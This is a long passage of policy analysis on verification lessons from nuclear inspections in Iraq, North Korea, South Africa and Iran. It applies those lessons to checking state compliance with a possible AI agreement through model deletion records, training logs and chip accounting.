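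In September, acting on intelligence, inspectors entered two buildings in central Baghdad and found papers that Iraq had failed to remove. Iraqi officials seized most of the papers and returned them about six hours later without the reports on weapons design. When the inspectors refused to give up other documents, the officials held them in a car park for several days. One progress report that the inspectors kept described work on an implosion bomb, and payrolls and organisation charts showed how large the programme was. Later teams traced Iraq's purchases and uncovered a secure, well-funded network for buying equipment abroad.

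The search succeeded because inspectors could combine these kinds of evidence. The photographs of Tarmiya meant little until someone familiar with calutrons saw them, and the images of the discs would have proved much less if inspectors had been unable to chase the trucks.

### Weapons destroyed without records

While inspectors were uncovering the nuclear programme, Iraq was secretly destroying other weapons. According to Iraqi statements in UNMOVIC's *Unresolved Disarmament Issues* (2003), Lieutenant-General Hussein Kamel, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law and the head of Iraq's military industries, gave the order in early July 1991. It covered missiles, bombs and warheads filled with chemical and biological agents, and stocks of the agents themselves. Resolution 687 required Iraq to get rid of all this, but under international supervision. Iraq did much of what the resolution demanded, but doing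 it in secret broke the resolution and left nobody able to check what had been destroyed.

Iraq later said it had wanted to remove items that would "complicate matters and prolong the process". In March 1992 it told UNSCOM that it had destroyed missiles and chemical weapons, but it went on hiding its biological programme. According to a paper written from UNSCOM's side and posted by the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies (2008), Iraq had originally declared 48 operational missiles and kept back another 85, nearly two-thirds of the force, along with 45 of its 75 "special" warheads. In November 1997, Iraq told the Security Council that it had carried out the destruction "entirely unrecorded" because it had not expected to have to prove it to anyone.

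Without records, inspectors had to work out what might remain by subtraction:

possible hidden stock = amount produced − amount used − amount destroyed

Suppose a state made 100 tonnes of nerve agent, used 60 tonnes in a war and poured away the other 40. If each figure in its records could be wrong by 10 per cent, the account might show as much as 20 tonnes missing when nothing is hidden (110 − 54 − 36). The same errors could also make the account balance while the state kept several tonnes.

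UNSCOM checked Iraq's story where it could. Iraq said, for example, that fifteen special warheads had arrived at Nibai on 8 July 1991 and that it had destroyed them the next day. Aerial photographs taken on 9 July showed no warheads and no destruction there. Photographs also disproved Iraq's claim to have destroyed missile launchers at Bismayah that July. Iraq then changed the date to October, after coaching its staff for six years to give the July date. If the revised account was true, Iraq had lied persistently about the details of something it had really done. Inspectors confirmed other Iraqi accounts, but they could not assume that the next one would be true.

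Iraq's declarations followed a similar pattern. The table draws on accounts by Thorne, FAS and UNMOVIC.

| Date | What Iraq declared or admitted | What it still left out |
|---|---|---|
| 18 April 1991 | No nuclear material usable in weapons | Its reactor fuel and the secret programme |
| 27 April 1991 | Material already under safeguards, 23 buildings at Tuwaitha and a uranium plant | Its enrichment and weapons sites |
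| 7 July 1991 | Three enrichment methods and nearly 400 tonnes of uranium | The purpose of Al Atheer |
| March 1992 | Secret destruction of missiles and chemical weapons | Its biological weapons programme |
| 1 July 1995 | Large-scale production of biological agents | Weapons filled with those agents |

Iraq titled several later versions of its declarations "full, final and complete". The nuclear declaration grew from a single page to a few dozen pages in 1992 and several thousand by 1997, as inspectors kept asking about discrepancies. In October 1997, the IAEA told the Security Council that it had an acceptable nuclear declaration. That month, UNSCOM called Iraq's latest account of its other programmes "incomplete", according to Disarmament Diplomacy's *False Dawn in Iraq* (1997).

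UNSCOM had a harder job than the nuclear inspectors, who could look for large plants and uranium particles, and who dug up and counted equipment that Iraq had buried in the desert. Inspectors can also count missile fragments, but it is much harder to establish how much liquid someone poured into the ground years earlier, or when.

### What Kamel's defection changed

In August 1995, Hussein Kamel fled to Jordan. Before learning what he would tell foreign governments, Iraq blamed him for the concealment and handed over boxes of papers, photographs and videotapes that it said he had stored on his chicken farm. It also made new disclosures, particularly about biological weapons, and gave the IAEA details of the crash programme, its centrifuges and its bomb design.

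After the defection, inspectors gained access to people as well as documents. Iraq had previously tended to offer the IAEA one spokesman for each technical subject, but Baute writes that the agency could now speak to all the relevant staff. It had already uncovered the broad extent of the nuclear programme, and could now check its findings against original reports and the recollections of those who had done the work. Iraq's National Monitoring Directorate reported in a paper that IAEA teams had carried out 573 inspections by July 1997.

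The defection also made Iraq harder to believe. For four years it had submitted declarations, guided inspectors round sites and denied having made biological weapons. It confessed fully only when it feared exposure, so governments had good reason to suspect that it would hide whatever Kamel did not know about. Releasing every remaining document would not remove that suspicion, because outsiders could not tell whether Iraq had held any back.

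The CIA later recognised this problem in an internal review of January 2006, *Misreading Intentions*, since published by the National Security Archive, a research institute in Washington. According to passages quoted by Time, the review concluded that Iraq's leaders appeared to have panicked in 1991 when inspections proved more intrusive than expected. Their later moves towards openness were clumsy but genuine, and American analysts took them as further proof of deception.

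### What was known in March 2003

The inspectors left Iraq in December 1998, just before American and British air strikes. By then the IAEA had removed all the weapons-usable nuclear material it knew of and overseen the destruction of more than 50,000 square metres of buildings. It had carried out 243 monitoring inspections in the six months to October 1998, at some 137 places, 37 of them for the first time (IAEA 1998). It had no indication that Iraq could still produce a significant amount of weapons-usable material. But the agency warned that "no indication" did not mean "non-existence", and thought it prudent to assume that Iraq had kept some documents and components.

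Inspections did not resume until 27 November 2002. UNMOVIC had meanwhile gone through a database of about a million entries and identified about 100 unresolved issues, which it grouped into 29 clusters. In January 2003, Blix told the Security Council that Iraq's records did not account for 6,500 chemical bombs and about 1,000 tonnes of agent. Most of the unresolved issues were gaps in UNMOVIC's knowledge, left open because Iraq's evidence was unconvincing. "In a few cases", other evidence contradicted Iraq's.

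The inspectors did find chemical warheads that Iraq had not acknowledged, and they ruled its Al Samoud 2 missiles illegal. UN News reported in *Iraq destroys six more banned missiles, to give UN VX and anthrax* (2003) that by early March Iraq had destroyed sixteen of the missiles and had agreed to propose a way to measure how much VX nerve agent and anthrax it had already destroyed. Iraq also dug up old bomb fragments to support its account.

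On 7 March, Blix told the Council that inspectors had found no underground facilities for making or storing chemical or biological weapons. He said he would rather have twice as much good information about where to look than twice as many inspectors (CNN, 2003). Mohamed ElBaradei, then head of the IAEA, reported that 247 inspections at 147 sites had produced no evidence that Iraq had revived its nuclear programme. He asked for more time to finish the work, but the invasion began less than two weeks later.

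The United States then formed the Iraq Survey Group to search the occupied country. According to the Acronym Institute, it had more than 1,200 American and British experts with unlimited access, and worked from May 2003 to September 2004. The group concluded that Iraq had destroyed its undeclared chemical weapons in 1991 and found no credible sign that it had resumed making them. Saddam had, however, hoped to resume chemical weapons work once sanctions ended. Charles Duelfer, who led the group in its final year, told the US Senate that Iraq had also destroyed its biological stockpile and ended its nuclear programme after the Gulf War, according to Arms Control Today's *Duelfer Disproves U.S. WMD Claims*.

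Several failures contributed to the misjudgement. The WMD Commission, a US government inquiry, criticised every stage of the intelligence process, starting with how little information the agencies had collected. The United States had no embassy in Iraq and few sources there. The Carnegie Endowment (2004) suggested that analysts had failed to allow for the decay of old weapons and had wrongly assumed that production would keep growing despite the inspections. Baute adds that, after four years without inspectors in Iraq, people took worst-case estimates at face value.

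Governments that believed Iraq was lying could point out that it usually had been, and that the Security Council had put the burden of proof on Iraq. These were good reasons to continue inspecting and to refuse to certify that Iraq had disarmed, but they were not evidence that any particular bomb existed. To conclude that Iraq still had the bombs it could not account for, analysts had to rule out bad records, secret destruction and wartime use that nobody had counted properly.

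Even occupying Iraq did not remove all doubt about its weapons. The Iraq Survey Group searched for well over a year, with no government left to obstruct it. In 2004 it recovered a few old chemical munitions and thought that more might turn up. Duelfer, who led the group, said he still could not definitively rule out that Iraq had moved weapons material abroad before the war, The Washington Times (2004) reported.

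### Could a state prove it had deleted a model?

A state could easily repeat Iraq's mistake with AI. Suppose a defence ministry has an unrestrained model when an agreement comes into force. Its officials decide to comply but are embarrassed to admit the model exists, so they delete every copy before the inspectors arrive. Two years later an engineer mentions the model to a journalist. The ministry now has to prove that it has no copies left of a model it never declared.

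A deletion log would not settle the matter, since the ministry could have written it afterwards and left copies out. Inspectors would need a record of every copy anyone had made since the end of training. That record would be credible only if it began before the state had anything to hide and was kept on equipment that the state's staff could not alter unnoticed. Inspectors could then trace each recorded copy and interview the people who had handled it. They still could not rule out a copy made through a route that the equipment did not monitor.

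Encryption might help more. If the weights had only ever left a secure machine in encrypted form, destroying the sole key would make every outside copy useless, including any that inspectors had not found. The state would still have to show that nobody had copied the key or taken out an unencrypted version. That is a smaller task than searching every drive in the country, but it is also impossible if the developers were careless about security during training.

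An agreement could reduce the problem by forbidding unsupervised deletion and giving states a period in which to declare old models without penalty. Inspectors would then see a model, and the records of who had used it, before the state deleted it. Where a model's history could no longer be recovered, inspectors could follow UNMOVIC's suggestion that stronger continuing monitoring might compensate for issues nobody could resolve. For AI, this would mean monitoring the chips on which a surviving copy might run.

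Negotiators should not expect to get the powers inspectors had in Iraq. The Security Council imposed those powers on a defeated country under sanctions, and paid for much of the work with Iraqi money. No major power would accept such terms voluntarily, and the United States and China can each veto any resolution that would impose them. Even with the right to enter any building in Iraq, UNSCOM took until early 1995 to gather overwhelming evidence of the biological weapons programme.

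## North Korea, South Africa and Iran: checking the first inventory

Iraq accepted inspectors because it had lost a war, whereas South Africa and North Korea let them in by signing ordinary safeguards agreements, South Africa in September 1991 and North Korea in January 1992. Under such an agreement, a state begins by sending the IAEA a report of all its nuclear material. This initial report is harder to check than any later one because inspectors were not there when the state made the material.

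The initial report supplies the opening stock in the accounting equation. Suppose a state has 108 kg of plutonium and reports 100 kg. Even if inspectors measured every later shipment and receipt perfectly, the account would balance each year without the other 8 kg, a full significant quantity. Inspectors can find the error only by working out the state's past production from what its reactors and plants have left behind.

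### What the samples from Yongbyon showed

North Korea sent its initial report on 4 May 1992. Fischer (1997), in *The DPRK's Violation of its NPT Safeguards Agreement with the IAEA*, notes that the country's safeguards agreement had come into force almost five years late. The report listed a small reactor at Yongbyon, north of Pyongyang, and a nearby "Radiochemical Laboratory". The laboratory was really a reprocessing plant, where operators dissolve spent reactor fuel and extract the plutonium.

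North Korea said it had separated plutonium there only once, in the spring of 1990, from some damaged fuel rods. Most accounts put the amount at 90 or 100 grams. Lewis, in *North Korean Reprocessing Campaigns*, reports the claim more exactly, as 62 grams recovered from 86 broken rods that contained about 90 grams. On any of these figures, North Korea had declared roughly a hundredth of a significant quantity.

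Inspectors sampled the plutonium and the waste. They also wiped the insides of the glove boxes, the sealed cabinets where workers handle freshly purified plutonium. The samples went to laboratories in Austria, elsewhere in Europe and in the United States. *North Korean Plutonium Production* (Albright, 1994) describes three results that did not fit the declaration.

One concerned dates. Plutonium contains a little plutonium-241, which decays into americium-241 with a half-life of about 14 years. Reprocessing removes the americium, so the count starts again from zero each time. If t is the number of years since separation, then to a close approximation:

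americium-241 ÷ plutonium-241 = e^(0.0485t) − 1

The ratio of americium-241 to plutonium-241 in separated plutonium is about 5 per cent after one year, 10 per cent after two and 16 per cent after three. If North Korea had separated plutonium only in 1990, all the samples examined in 1992 should have shown a ratio near 10 per cent. The IAEA's results instead pointed to North Korea having separated plutonium in 1989, 1990 and 1991.

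The isotopic proportions of the plutonium also did not match those of the waste. In a reactor, uranium-238 turns into plutonium-239, and some of that absorbs another neutron and becomes plutonium-240, so the share of plutonium-240 rises the longer the fuel stays in. Reprocessing is a chemical process and does not separate these isotopes, so the plutonium product and the traces left in the waste should have had the same proportions if both came from the same rods. Lewis repeats an IAEA official's comparison with a pair of gloves, one red and one green. The agency had to look for the two missing gloves, meaning waste that matched the plutonium and plutonium that matched the waste.

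The proportions also implied that the fuel had been in the reactor longer, or at higher power, than North Korea claimed, and that each rod therefore contained more plutonium.

The inspectors could not tell from this evidence how much plutonium was missing. A wipe from a glove box can show that somebody handled plutonium there in 1989, but a gram leaves much the same residue as a kilogram. The agency considered two explanations for the extra plutonium. North Korea might have secretly reprocessed fuel from an older, Soviet-supplied research reactor, which would have yielded a few tens of grams at most, or it might have taken more rods from the newer reactor, which could have yielded several kilograms.

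North Korea replied that waste from a 1975 experiment had mixed with the newer waste, and that the IAEA had misjudged how unevenly the reactor irradiated its fuel. Some American and IAEA officials thought this could account for a few of the anomalies, though not for those in the glove boxes. North Korea produced few operating records to support its case.

### Two waste sites and a special inspection

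Reprocessing leaves a large volume of radioactive liquid that operators have to store somewhere. If inspectors could find and measure all of it, they could estimate how much fuel North Korea had dissolved.

American satellite photographs showed two sites worth inspecting. One was an outdoor concrete structure with round and square holes, a layout typical of waste stores at Soviet-supplied reactors. Later photographs showed it covered with earth and landscaping. The other was a building 50 metres long, about 150 metres east of the Radiochemical Laboratory. Early photographs showed two storeys, and later ones showed a single storey with soil banked up around the level below. Trenches, apparently for pipes, had once run between the building and the laboratory. An American official told Albright that North Korea had disguised both sites shortly before inspections began.

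Inspectors had already been inside the building in September 1992, under North Korea's standing invitation to see any site in the country. They saw an ordinary one-storey building under military control and had no equipment that could have detected a basement. When they asked to return and take samples from underneath, North Korea withdrew the invitation.

The IAEA's *Report by the Director General of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1993) records the exchanges that followed. North Korea argued that the sites were military and unrelated to its nuclear programme, and that the agency was relying on information from a third party. The agency replied that a military label did not exempt a site from inspection, and that its doubts had begun with its own samples. On 9 February 1993, Hans Blix formally requested access to both sites and to the relevant records. The Board of Governors backed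 him on 25 February and told him to report back within a month.

On 12 March, North Korea gave notice that it was leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which allows withdrawal after three months if a state believes its supreme interests are in danger. On 1 April the Board found North Korea in non-compliance and reported it to the Security Council. In May the Council voted only to "invite" it to comply. North Korea suspended its withdrawal a day before it would have taken effect, but still kept inspectors out of both sites.

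The samples and photographs worked well for detection, giving the agency specific questions and two precise locations, but the agency could not make North Korea let inspectors in. A state that expects the findings to be damaging may prefer the penalties for refusing, especially if the Security Council is unlikely to agree on any.

### How the reactor's history was lost

The agency could also estimate past production from the reactor's fuel rods, which held a record of how long they had been inside. If North Korea was telling the truth, nearly all of them had been there since the reactor started in 1986. Checking a few hundred rods from chosen positions would have been enough to test this.

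In May 1994, North Korea began unloading the reactor without the arrangements the agency had asked for. It had said the job would take two months, but it brought in a faster machine, worked round the clock and had removed almost half the fuel by 27 May. It offered to let inspectors sample rods from the storage pond afterwards. They refused because they could not interpret the measurements without knowing where in the core each rod had been. The Los Angeles Times (1994) reported that Blix warned the agency would soon be unable to verify how much plutonium the country had produced. On 2 June the agency declared that it could no longer do this. All the rods were still in a pond that inspectors were watching, but their original order in the core was lost.

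That October, the United States and North Korea signed the Agreed Framework, under which North Korea froze its plutonium plants in return for fuel oil and two modern power reactors. North Korea did not have to open the suspected waste sites until much of the reactor project was finished, which Fischer took to mean at least five years. Washington had decided to accept not knowing how much plutonium North Korea had already made, as long as it made no more. That was a reasonable trade, since even the high estimates were only enough for one or two bombs, while the larger reactors under construction would have produced enough for several every year.

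American intelligence agencies thought North Korea had secretly separated enough plutonium for "one, possibly two" weapons, reportedly 8 to 9 kg, although the State Department's intelligence bureau dissented. Their suspicions rested partly on a 70-day reactor shutdown in 1989, when operators could have changed the fuel. In May 2008, North Korea gave an American delegation about 18,000 pages of daily logs, production notes and receipts from the reactor and the reprocessing plant, according to the Arms Control Association. Albright, a prominent outside analyst of the programme, said the records were consistent with North Korea's account and would be extremely hard to forge. The dispute remained open, and Lewis suggested that outsiders might never know the answer and that North Korea's original declaration could have been roughly true.

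### The uranium programme

In 2002 the United States accused North Korea of pursuing a different route to a bomb, through enriched uranium. That November the CIA estimated that an enrichment plant was at least three years from operation and would be able to make enough enriched uranium for two or more weapons a year, according to the Nautilus Institute's *DPRK Briefing Book*. North Korea denied having an enrichment programme.

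Uranium enrichment by centrifuge involves no reactor, spent fuel or reprocessing waste, so inspectors could have opened both sites in 1993 and accounted for every gram of North Korea's plutonium without learning anything about enrichment.

American laboratories happened to find particles of highly enriched uranium on the 18,000 pages about the plutonium programme, according to Reuters' *New doubts seen on N.Korean nuclear plan*, which cited The Washington Post. The Defense Intelligence Agency dated a single particle to about three and a half years earlier and argued that North Korea must have enriched the uranium itself. The Energy Department replied that the traces could have come from centrifuge equipment that Pakistan had supplied in the 1990s. Arms Control Wonk's *NORK HEU 3 1/2 Years Old?* (2009) quotes an expert panel's view that dating such small, recent particles is "extremely difficult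 or even impossible". The same kind of radioactive dating had worked on North Korea's plutonium, but it was of little use on a tiny particle of young uranium because too few atoms had decayed.

In November 2010, North Korea showed the plant to visitors. Hecker (2010), in *A Return Trip to North Korea's Yongbyon Nuclear Complex*, describes looking down from an observation deck and being stunned to see rows of centrifuges where he had expected a few small groups. His hosts said there were 2,000 and that they were running, which he could not confirm. He estimated that the plant could make up to 40 kg of highly enriched uranium a year, more than one significant quantity, if its operators rearranged it.

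The plant stood in the middle of Yongbyon, in a building that Hecker had visited in February 2008, when it was a workshop for fuel rods. His hosts said construction had started in April 2009, the year North Korea expelled its inspectors. No outsider had publicly identified the plant, even though Yongbyon was one of the most closely watched sites in the world, so Hecker worried that another like it existed elsewhere.

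### South Africa's open books

Inspectors had a bigger task in South Africa but far less trouble. The country joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty on 10 July 1991, and the first team arrived in November to check its inventory.

IAEA inspectors soon had reason to suspect a weapons programme, because South Africa was storing a large amount of weapon-grade uranium metal. They were right, but South Africa had dismantled its bombs before joining the Non-Proliferation Treaty and had no duty to declare them. President F. W. de Klerk announced their existence only in March 1993. By then, inspectors had been checking material for over a year without being told that it came from dismantled weapons. Six of the bombs had been usable, according to *Detect, Dismantle, and Disarm*, a comparison of four IAEA inspection cases.

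*Nuclear verification in South Africa*, by three IAEA officials, von Baeckmann, Dillon and Perricos (1995), describes how inspectors compared the declaration with operating and accounting records written at the time, and measured the material itself. They report that this took months and depended on the South African authorities giving inspectors access to closed plants and old records. After de Klerk's speech, the agency added nuclear weapons specialists to the team. Inspectors could also question people who had worked on the bombs and visit former weapons sites.

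The central calculation concerned a closed pilot plant at Valindaba, near Pretoria, which had enriched the uranium for the bombs. An enrichment plant splits incoming uranium into an enriched product and a much larger quantity of leftovers, called tails. It creates no uranium-235, so:

uranium-235 in the feed = uranium-235 in the product + uranium-235 in the tails

In an invented example, a plant takes in 100 tonnes of natural uranium, which contains 711 kg of uranium-235. Its operator declares 400 kg of product at 90 per cent, containing 360 kg. The remaining 351 kg should be in 99.6 tonnes of tails, at an average concentration of 0.352 per cent. If inspectors measure the tails and get 0.352, the account balances. But if their average is wrong by 0.025 of a percentage point, the error amounts to about 25 kg of uranium-235, which is enough for a bomb.

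Inspectors therefore could not prove from the tails alone that South Africa had declared everything. They also relied on the plant's daily records, which showed when it was running and when it had broken down. The agency concluded that the declared amount of highly enriched uranium was consistent with what the plant could have produced, which leaves room for a discrepancy within the margin of error. South Africa had also destroyed the bomb designs and other technical documents before the announcement, so inspectors had to reconstruct part of the weapons work from what people told them and the equipment that was left.

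*Detect, Dismantle, and Disarm* compares South Africa with Iraq, North Korea and Libya. It concludes that a state's willingness to show it was complying mattered most, and that technology was never the limiting factor. This is broadly right, but less encouraging than it sounds, because inspectors learned most from the states that had the least left to hide. A government's willingness is also easiest to judge after the inspection has gone well, and Iraq's experience suggests that a state can become willing too late for others to recognize it.

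An incomplete first inventory does not always mean a hidden bomb programme either. Egypt left imported uranium compounds, uranium metal and some unused fuel rods off its initial list. South Korea found unreported laboratory experiments in 2004 while preparing its first declaration under the Additional Protocol. The Board declared neither country non-compliant. Goldschmidt (2009), who had run the agency's safeguards department, argues in *Exposing Nuclear Non-compliance* that it should have declared both non-compliant, because failing to declare material is a breach whatever the motive. An advantage of his rule is that inspectors do not have to judge intentions. Whether a state had military reasons for the omission still affects how seriously others should take it.

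### Iran's old particles and new gaps

In Iran, inspectors used environmental samples to uncover work that had ended well over a decade earlier. From 2019, they collected wipes at places Iran had never declared, including a warehouse at Turquzabad and a former pilot plant at Varamin, and laboratories found particles of processed uranium. In a report of 31 May 2025, the IAEA concluded that these two places and a third, Lavisan-Shian, had been part of an undeclared, structured nuclear programme that lasted until the early 2000s. It found no credible indication that such a programme was still running, but it could not establish what had happened to the uranium, which Iran might have used up, mixed with declared stock or kept.

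The agency soon lost sight of much of the declared programme as well. On 12 June 2025, Iran notified it of a new enrichment plant at Isfahan, and inspectors were due to visit on 13 June. Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear sites that morning, and the United States later joined in. The inspectors never saw the plant. Weiss (2026) reported in *IAEA unable to verify Iran's uranium stockpile* that in November 2026 the agency still did not know exactly where the plant was or whether it contained nuclear material.

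The agency last estimated Iran's stock of uranium enriched to 60 per cent at 440.9 kg, as of 13 June 2025, which contains roughly ten significant quantities of uranium-235. Libnanews' *Iran* (2026) rightly notes that this figure is not a current inventory, and that the agency's inability to verify the material is not evidence that Iran has diverted it. Inspectors could visit the Bushehr power plant in September 2026, but not the bombed sites. A second war, which began in February 2026, damaged more facilities, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take 'steps' towards inspections*. At a Board meeting on 19 November, the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling", according to Murphy's *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (2026).

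If inspectors return, they will in effect have to check a first inventory again. Iran will give them a figure for its stock, some of which may be under rubble, and they will have to reconstruct what happened to the material during the months they missed.

### Could inspectors reconstruct past AI training?

The isotopes at Yongbyon were useful because making plutonium unavoidably produced them and because they decay at a fixed rate. North Korea therefore could not hide the age of plutonium made in 1989 by reporting a different date.

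AI training leaves nothing quite like this. The chips turn electricity into heat, which carries no record of the calculation. The only evidence left is the model itself and any records that people kept or forgot to delete. Testing the model can sometimes disprove a developer's claim about when training ended. If the model can describe an event from June that nobody could have predicted, its training did not end in May. But inspectors can run this test only on a model they already have, and a developer can make a model look older by leaving recent material out of its training data.

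The other evidence consists of records, and a state would find some of them much easier to forge than others.

| Evidence | What it might contradict | What forging it would take |
|---|---|---|
| Training logs | When a run took place and how much computing it used | Very little, unless inspectors can repeat parts of the run |
| Power bills | A claim that a site was idle or smaller than it was | Help from the electricity company, which the state may own |
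| Wear on chips | A claim that chips were new or lightly used | Wear is hard to reverse, but the state can show inspectors different chips |
| Purchase records | A claim about how much equipment the state bought | Matching changes in the books of sellers, shippers and customs offices, some of them abroad |

Inspectors would do best to compare a state's figures for training, chips and electricity with one another, as the IAEA did with plutonium and waste. Suppose a state says it used 10 trillion tokens to train a model with 52 billion active parameters, the same number as Mistral's Large 4. At six operations per parameter per token, the training takes about 3 × 10²⁴ operations. If each H100 performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, 3,000 of them need about 30 days. At 1.4 kilowatts per chip, including cooling, they use about 3,000 megawatt-hours. If the site's electricity bill for that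 month is twice as high as this implies, the state needs to explain the difference.

It may have a legitimate explanation, such as customers using other models on the same site. A bill gives only the total, without separating lawful from unlawful work, so it cannot provide the kind of evidence that the plutonium-240 did.

The method also works only for large omissions. Retraining the same model on a billion tokens, about as much text as ten thousand books, might be more than enough to remove a restraint. It would take a ten-thousandth of the computing and about 300 kilowatt-hours, roughly what a European household uses in a month. No inspector would notice that in a data centre's electricity bill, and it would not noticeably wear the chips.

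Training logs contain the detail that bills lack, but they are only text files, and software can now generate years of consistent entries with little effort. Albright was confident in the 18,000 pages because making so many entries agree with one another would have taken so much work. The length of a record is therefore much weaker evidence than it was in 2008. A better test would be to ask for intermediate versions of the model saved during training, pick one at random and repeat the next stretch of the run. If the result resembles the next saved version, the log is probably genuine. The match need not be exact, because chips can round numbers slightly differently from one run to the next, and a skilled forger could try to hide within that tolerance.

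Even a genuine log covers only the run it describes. North Korea's reactor records could all have been accurate while it built an enrichment programme elsewhere. Inspectors might still learn something from incidental details, as American analysts did when they found particles of enriched uranium on those records. A log from a declared data centre could include the address of an undeclared server, or the account name of an engineer who supposedly worked on something else. A careful state would remove such details if it knew which ones mattered.

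Much of this evidence will disappear without anyone meaning to hide anything. Developers delete intermediate versions of models to save storage, and they move or sell old chips. Evidence can also be lost quickly. At Yongbyon, North Korea took only a few weeks to unload the fuel rods and destroy their order while inspectors watched. A ban on unsupervised deletion would therefore have to cover training records as well as models, and start on the day states sign, well before the first inspection. States could also deposit hashes of their logs with an outside body as they write them. A government could then not rewrite a log later without being detected, though it could still leave a run out of the log.

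Negotiators may end up focusing on what happens after the agreement begins, as the United States did in 1994. Their best upper limit on what a state had trained by then would come from the number of chips it had before signing.

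## Records of chips: what can be counted when models cannot

A state can copy a model without anything going missing, but it cannot copy a chip. Inspectors could therefore keep accounts of chips much as the IAEA keeps accounts of plutonium. These accounts are half of compute accounting, which means checking that declared activity explains all AI chips and all large uses of them. For one country over one year:

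expected stock = opening stock + production + imports − exports − verified scrap

unexplained remainder = expected stock − chips that inspectors find

Suppose a country starts the year with 500,000 AI chips, makes 50,000, imports 200,000, exports 20,000 and scraps 10,000 while inspectors watch. It should end the year with 720,000. If inspectors find 690,000, the country has 30,000 to explain.

Many of those chips may still be in crates. According to *AI Chip Owners*, a database from the research group Epoch AI, sellers may record a sale when chips reach the server assembler. Installation can then take weeks or months. At 200,000 imports a year, two months of deliveries come to about 33,000 chips, which is more than the remainder. Inspectors should therefore visit the warehouses before they accuse anyone.

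A chip should stay in the accounts until an inspector has seen its remains, to avoid a dispute like the one over the weapons Iraq destroyed without supervision.

### What an error of one per cent could hide

If a large plant handles 8 tonnes of plutonium a year and measures it with an uncertainty of 1 per cent, someone could remove 80 kg, or ten significant quantities, without the loss standing out from measurement error. Closing the accounts every month helps, because 1 per cent of a month's plutonium is about 6.7 kg, just under one significant quantity. But an instrument that reads slightly low in January will probably do the same in February, and someone could still take a small amount each month.

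The same sum for chips starts from a world stock of 20.2 million, the figure that Koopmanschap and Barten use.

| | Plutonium plant | World stock of AI chips |
|---|---|---|
| Amount in the account | 8,000 kg a year | 20.2 million |
| One per cent of it | 80 kg | 202,000 |
| Amount worth worrying about | 8 kg (one significant quantity) | 100,000 (one very large cluster) |
| How many of these 1 per cent could hide | 10 | 2 |

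The chip account looks five times better only because the benchmark of 100,000 chips is so large. A data centre of that size was the largest in the world in September 2024, according to Epoch AI. A site could run the 5,000 simultaneous tasks worked out earlier with 1,600 H100s, and 1 per cent of the chips would be enough for 126 hidden sites of that size, or for about 12,600 of the sixteen-chip machines that can run Mistral's Large 4.

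Unlike plutonium, chips are separate objects with serial numbers, so they can be counted exactly. A discrepancy in a chip account concerns particular chips, and inspectors can ask to see them by number. An error of 1 per cent would therefore come from poor records, and better records could reduce it.

### Who owns the chips now

Existing public records fall well short of that standard. Koopmanschap and Barten use ownership figures from Epoch AI, which run to the end of 2025 and link 15.7 million of the 20.2 million chips to the company that owns them. Of the other 4.5 million, 1.12 million belong to unnamed Chinese customers and 3.36 million to a mix of smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace many of these chips, leaving about a million unaccounted for. They treat that million, which is a rough judgement rather than a calculated figure,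 as an approximate limit on the size of the largest hidden cluster.

They also call all of these "chips", although the numbers match Epoch AI's totals in H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) puts Google's holdings at around 5 million H100-equivalents, roughly a quarter of the world total, and the Chinese share at just over 5 per cent. Both proportions fit a total of 20.2 million H100-equivalents. The number of physical chips is smaller, because newer ones are faster. In the third quarter of 2026, Broadcom shipped about 800,000 of the chips it helps Google to make, with the computing power of 2 million H100s. At that ratio, 202,000 H100-equivalents would be about 80,000 physical chips. An inspector should count each model of chip separately before converting to H100-equivalents, because a surplus of slow chips could otherwise hide a shortage of fast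 ones.

A chip can be untraced without being missing. Epoch AI's "Other" category of owners includes dozens of smaller cloud companies, firms that buy their own hardware, national laboratories and government-supported projects. Most of them don't publish what they own, though they have no reason to hide it.

Records can identify a chip's owner without showing where the chip is. Epoch AI assigns chips to owners using company accounts, analysts' estimates and press reports, but does not record which country the chips are in. According to its *AI data centers*, Epoch AI could link an estimated 44 per cent of global AI computing to known sites by September 2026. Knowing who owns a chip also gives little indication of who uses it, since OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all their chips from other companies.

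Outside estimates of chip totals have large margins of error. In Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, the upper end of most 90 per cent ranges is about twice the lower end. The range for the computing power of Google's own chips is 3.1 to 4.5 million H100-equivalents, and the difference would fill fourteen clusters of 100,000 H100s each. In April 2026, Epoch AI (2026) corrected its world total, which had been too high by around a million H100-equivalents, or 5 per cent, because some of Oracle's chips had been counted twice. Inspectors who could read the sellers' invoices should be able to count chips far more accurately than outsiders working from press reports, but nobody has yet shown that their counts would be accurate to within 1 per cent.

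The total is also out of date. Broadcom's shipments in that one quarter of 2026 equalled about a tenth of the 2025 total. The computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*.

### Why the factories are the best place to start

An inspector who wanted to count every new AI chip would have few companies to visit. Koopmanschap and Barten list the main ones. TSMC, in Taiwan, makes almost all advanced processors. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the extreme ultraviolet machines that chip factories need to print the finest circuits. AI chips also need high-bandwidth memory, which sits beside the processor and feeds it data quickly, and only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron produce it. Joining the processor to the memory takes advanced packaging, which no other company currently does on a scale comparable to TSMC's.

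These companies' records can be checked against one another. Epoch AI's *AI chip components documentation* describes checking the number of components implied by its sales estimates against independent estimates of supply. An inspector could do the same with records of actual deliveries. Suppose a certain chip needs eight stacks of memory, and the memory makers have shipped 8.4 million stacks for it. If the chip's designer reports a million finished chips, 400,000 stacks are left over, enough for another 50,000 chips. Packaging failures may have ruined those stacks, but the designer ought to have the ruined parts or a record of them. To hide 50,000 chips from this check, someone would have to falsify the records of companies in several countries.

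A secret factory for frontier AI chips is unlikely for now. Koopmanschap and Barten judge that it would have to be too large and complex to stay covert, and they expect this to hold for some years. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2026) reports that even the open industry cannot keep up with demand, since new manufacturing capacity takes years to build.

Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, argue for tracking chips instead of relying on a search for secret data centres. They note that the chip supply chain is narrow and that chips are closer than buildings to the activity an agreement would regulate. They also expect covert data centres to be hard to detect. They add that developers are learning to spread one training run over many sites, so a state could replace one conspicuous building with twenty inconspicuous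 ones. Inference is even easier to spread out because it can manage with slower connections. Scher and Thiergart would still monitor data centres, but they expect chips to be the more reliable guide.

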